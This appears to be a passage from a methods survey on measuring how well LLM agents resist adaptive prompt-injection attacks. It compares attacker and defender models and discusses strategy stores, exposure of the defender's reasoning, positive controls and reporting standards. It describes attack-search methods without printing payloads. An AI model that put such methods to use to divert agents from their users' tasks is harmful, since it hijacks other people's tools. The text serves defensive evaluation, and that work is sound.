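RETA had the lowest average attack success rate, 2.9%. According to He and colleagues, successful attacks on it took a median of 19 rounds, compared with 11 for MetaSecAlign. The comparison of rounds is weak because it leaves out every failed attack, is based on 7 successes against RETA and 30 against MetaSecAlign, and combines attackers that define a round differently. Under adaptive attack, RETA's agent completed the user's task less often than any other version tested, in 55.8% of runs compared with 69.2% for MetaSecAlign.

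### Resistance after k attempts

In a larger comparison, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested seven models on 100 invented scenarios. In each, the defending model uses tools to carry out a user's request, and the attacker tries to make it call a particular unrelated tool. In the published example, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the attacker wants the model to add an entry to a health log.

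Most of these calls would do no harm. The researchers chose harmless goals because a model may refuse a dangerous action even if it is bad at ignoring stray instructions. The results therefore measure how easily a model can be diverted, not how much damage an attacker could do.

For each scenario, 16 copies of the attacking model search in parallel, with at most 20 queries each, so the cap is 320. If Tⱼ is the number of the first query that succeeds in scenario j, resistance after k attempts is

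R(k) = (1/n) Σ 1[Tⱼ > k],

the share of the n scenarios in which none of the first k queries succeeds. This share can only fall as k grows.

A tester can't work out R(100) from R(1). *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe, quotes results for Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and more than 99%. Some cases are evidently much harder to break than others, so two agents with the same one-attempt rate could differ widely after a hundred.

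### Four attackers and seven defenders

Kurakin and colleagues used four Gemini models as attackers. The table shows the percentage of scenarios each defender resisted. The first four result columns are for 150 queries, and the last is for the full budget with the strongest attacker.

| Defender | 3.6 Flash attacks | 3.7 Flash attacks | 3.8 Flash attacks | 4 Argon attacks | 4 Argon attacks, 320 queries |
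|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The attacker searches afresh against every defender, so each cell is like one on the diagonal of the *AdvSim* matrix.

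Gemini 4 Argon is clearly the most resistant of the seven. But a tester with only the three Flash attackers would have had no successes in 300 searches and might have concluded that Argon was immune. When Argon is the attacker, resistance falls to 87% after 150 queries and 66% after 320. Of the 34 successful attacks, 21 came after the 150th query, so there is no sign that successes were tapering off by the 320-query cap.

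The 87% comes from Argon attacking a copy of itself. If models were especially good at breaking their own copies, Argon would look weaker than it is. The Flash models show no sign of this. In the nine combinations of Flash attackers and Flash defenders, each model resisted its own attacks 1 to 3 points better than an additive model predicts, a difference that could be due to chance.

The ranking of Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash depends on the attacker. 3.7 Flash leads by 3 and 5 points against the first two attackers, and 3.8 Flash leads by 3 points against each of the others. With 100 scenarios, the standard error of such a difference is about 6 points if the results are independent, so these gaps are too small to rank the two models. The paper also gives two figures, 11% and 17%, for what should be the same combination of 3.8 Flash attacking 3.6 Flash. This 6-point discrepancy is larger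 than any gap between 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash in the table.

Elsewhere in the table, the order is mostly stable but the gaps vary. Gemini 3.7 Flash leads Kimi K3 by 70 points when 3.6 Flash attacks, by 26 when Argon attacks with 150 queries, and by 5 with 320. At the full budget, four of the seven defenders are down to 1%, so the strongest attack can't distinguish between them, just as the weaker attacks can't measure Argon's weaknesses. Comparing both groups requires several values of k, which is also the reason for preferring effort curves to a single budget in Section 8.

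### One defender, eight results

The attackers did not start from nothing. Kurakin and colleagues had collected a store of successful strategies by repeatedly running the test against an older Gemini model. In the main experiment they gave this store to every attacker and left it unchanged. They also tried an empty store and one that started empty and grew during the test. In a separate experiment, they let the attacker read the defender's reasoning. All the results below are for one defender, Gemini 3.8 Flash:

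| Attacker | Strategy store | Defender's reasoning | Queries | Resistance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 Flash | Prepared | Hidden | 150 | 73 |
| 3.8 Flash | Prepared | Visible | 150 | 61 |
| 3.8 Flash | Empty | Hidden | 150 | 91 |
| 3.8 Flash | Empty, then growing | Hidden | 150 | 61 |
| 4 Argon | Prepared | Hidden | 150 | 34 |
| 4 Argon | Prepared | Hidden | 320 | 10 |
| 4 Argon | Empty | Hidden | 150 | 35 |
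| 4 Argon | Empty, then growing | Hidden | 150 | 5 |

Emptying the store raised measured resistance from 73% to 91% against the weaker attacker, 3.8 Flash, but only from 34% to 35% against the stronger one, Argon. Argon could apparently find on its own what 3.8 Flash needed from the store. A developer who tested with 3.8 Flash and an empty store would report 91% for a model whose resistance can fall to 5% under the same limit of 150 queries per scenario.

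The store still biases the comparison between defenders. They all faced the same strategies, but those strategies were developed against an older Gemini model, so they may work better on Gemini models, especially older ones, than on others. This can't explain the poor results of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, because correcting for it would raise the Gemini scores and widen the gap. But it could affect Gemini 4 Argon's lead over its predecessors. A tester could check by preparing a second store against a model outside the comparison, much as Section 3 recommended for test items.

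A store of attack strategies that grows during the test creates a different problem. The attacker adds a strategy only when an attack succeeds, so it collects more strategies against a weak defender, and its store stays empty against a defender that is never broken. This may be realistic, since real attackers also learn from success, but it makes a score depend on the order of the scenarios. The usual standard errors no longer apply, because they assume that scenarios are independent.

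When the attacker could read the defender's reasoning, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance fell by 12 points and 3.7 Flash's by only 2, from 70% to 68%. The ranking of the two models reversed again, though the margins are still small for 100 scenarios.

More information does not always produce a better attack. When Ma and colleagues gave their attacker the classifier's scores and the reason each attempt against PIGuard had failed, attack success fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. An attacker can ignore information, so extra access can't make the true worst case milder. The search used the information badly, producing attacks that passed the filter but no longer worked on the agent.

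The attacking model also mattered much less in that study. Three models reached success rates between 24.9% and 28.0% against PIGuard. Doubling the budget from six rounds to twelve raised the rate only to 30.8%, although most of that gain came from the travel tasks, where the search had not levelled off by the sixth round. How sensitive a result is to the attacker seems to vary with the defence and the tasks, so testers need to measure it each time.

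### Different starting points for each defender

In Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios, the attack arrives after the defender has made several tool calls. The researchers regenerated the conversation up to that point for each defender, repeating the run until the model made the expected sequence of calls. Each model therefore starts from a conversation it could have produced itself, unlike a car in an open-loop test (Section 1).

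The disadvantage is that two models no longer face exactly the same scenario. The models have made the same calls, but the wording around those calls may differ, and some wordings may make a model easier to divert. Repeating the opening until a model makes the expected calls also selects which runs are tested. A model that makes those calls nine times in ten starts from a typical run, whereas one that makes them once in twenty starts from an unusual one. The direction of this bias is unknown, but testers could estimate its size by generating several openings per model and also running each model from the others' openings.

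Scoring could introduce another bias. An attack counts as successful only if the model calls the tool the attacker specified, with exactly the same numerical arguments and almost identical text. If a model obeys the attacker but copies a number wrongly, it counts as having resisted, so a careless model could look safer than a careful one that is equally likely to obey.

The systems tested also differ somewhat from the products people use, because the researchers switched off the protections that normally surround the Gemini models. In a separate experiment with those protections on, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted attack in 74 of 80 AgentDojo cases. In the main test it resisted between 1% and 17%, depending on the attacker and the number of queries. The separate experiment used GLM-5.3 as the attacker, allowed only 25 queries and set different goals, so the protections may account for only part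 of the difference.

### Failed attack runs

An attack search that never succeeds is weak evidence that an agent resists prompt injection. In *RAISED* (October 2026), Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues train models to ignore injected instructions. With their Gemma model, this reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0%. They then tried PISmith, an adaptive attacker trained by reinforcement learning. In most combinations of model and defence, its reward stayed at exactly zero, so it had nothing to learn from.

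They write that a failed optimisation run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness", leave the runs out of their results and limit their claims to fixed attacks, although they could have presented the failures as a perfect defence.

PISmith can succeed in other conditions. In tests by He and colleagues, with 80 queries per case, it broke the undefended Qwen3-4B in 25% of cases and the version with MetaSecAlign in 12.5%. Ma and colleagues first gave it the same budget as their own attacker, then the longer training its inventors had used, and its performance improved substantially with the longer training. An equal budget can therefore be unfair to an attacker that is slow to get started, and a comparison between defences can be less reliable if one of them delays the attacker's first success.

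Testers can guard against this with a positive control, a target that a working attacker ought to break. The obvious choice is the undefended model. If the attacker fails there too, its failure against the defended version is no evidence that the defence works. Success on the control is some evidence that the attacker works, but not proof, because an attacker that breaks an undefended model may still get no useful signal when a filter blocks all its early attempts.

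Narisetty and colleagues' test of Progent shows why the control matters. They ran a standard attack and a handwritten adaptive one, three times each, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B as the agent:

| Tasks | No defence, standard attack (%) | Progent, standard attack (%) | Progent, adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Slack (messaging) | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Workspace | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
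| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

No attack succeeded on the workspace tasks even without a defence. The researchers recognise that those tasks therefore can't separate one defence from another, yet including them lowers all three averages by a third. The adaptive attack also did worse on average than the standard one, so its 2.6% success rate can't be Progent's worst case. The more successful of the two attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time on banking tasks and 10.8% on Slack tasks.

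Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The three runs gave similar results, but this shows only that this attack is consistently weak against Progent, and a better one might not be. Ma and colleagues' search reached 7.7% against Progent on AgentDojo, with a different model as the agent.

### Attacks replayed from a competition

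Human attackers are an alternative to automated search. In a large public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues (2026), participants looked for prompt injections that worked on leading models and often found them. Developers can now replay the collected attacks on newer models. Kurakin and colleagues report that, by the autumn of 2026, these attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

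A replay is a fixed test, even though the attackers originally adapted their attacks to specific models. Those models are the source systems, and a model released later is only a target, like the retrained KataGo that the old opponent could no longer beat (Section 8). A fresh attack succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 34% of Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios. The two prompt injection tests also differ in their scenarios and goals, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference between under 1% and 34%.

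Replayed attacks are still useful for checking whether a new version has brought back an old weakness. They require few resources to run, and every model faces the same text. They work best for ranking models when none of those models was a target in the competition. Even then, developers may have trained on the published attacks, which would give their models the kind of familiarity seen in Section 4. Once several models score below 1%, the test can hardly distinguish between them.

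### What a comparable report must fix

An attack success rate depends on both the attacker and the defender, so evaluators should test every defender against the same attacking model and report its exact version and settings. The tests should include the strongest attacker available. Attackers improve quickly, so this year's score may look worse than last year's only because the attacker is better. Keeping one older attacker in each new test, or rerunning some older defenders against the new attacker, would make scores from different dates comparable.

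The budget should cover all the resources the attacker uses, including its own computing and any queries made while preparing strategies, as well as queries to the defender. Results at several values of k are more informative than a result at one, but they depend on how the search was planned. After 150 queries, Kurakin and colleagues' 16 parallel searchers had made about nine each. An attacker limited to 150 queries from the start might have used fewer searchers and given each more queries, so R(150) from a search planned for 320 queries may be too high.

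The attacker's prior knowledge includes stored strategies, earlier attacks and any training against related systems. A report should identify the systems this knowledge came from, since they are source systems even if they don't appear in the results. It should also state whether the attacker carries anything over from one scenario or defender to the next.

Access covers what the attacker can see and what it knows about the defence. Nasr and colleagues distinguish full access to a model's parameters, access to the probabilities of its outputs, and access to the output alone. Reports on agents need further detail, such as whether the attacker sees the agent's reasoning or tool calls, or learns only whether an attempt succeeded. Ma and colleagues' attacker did not know which defence it faced, whereas Narisetty and colleagues argue that an attacker should know this. Both kinds of test are legitimate,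 but their results are not comparable.

The meaning of a failure to break a system depends on the search's stopping rule. Kurakin and colleagues' search ends at the first success, when every searcher has used its queries, or at an overall limit on time or cost. If a run hits the time limit after 90 queries, it does not show that the system would resist 150, so a report should record the system as unbroken after 90. Testers should also decide in advance what counts as success and how many times they may restart a search that gets no signal. If they restart failed searches against one system but accept them against another, the second will look safer.
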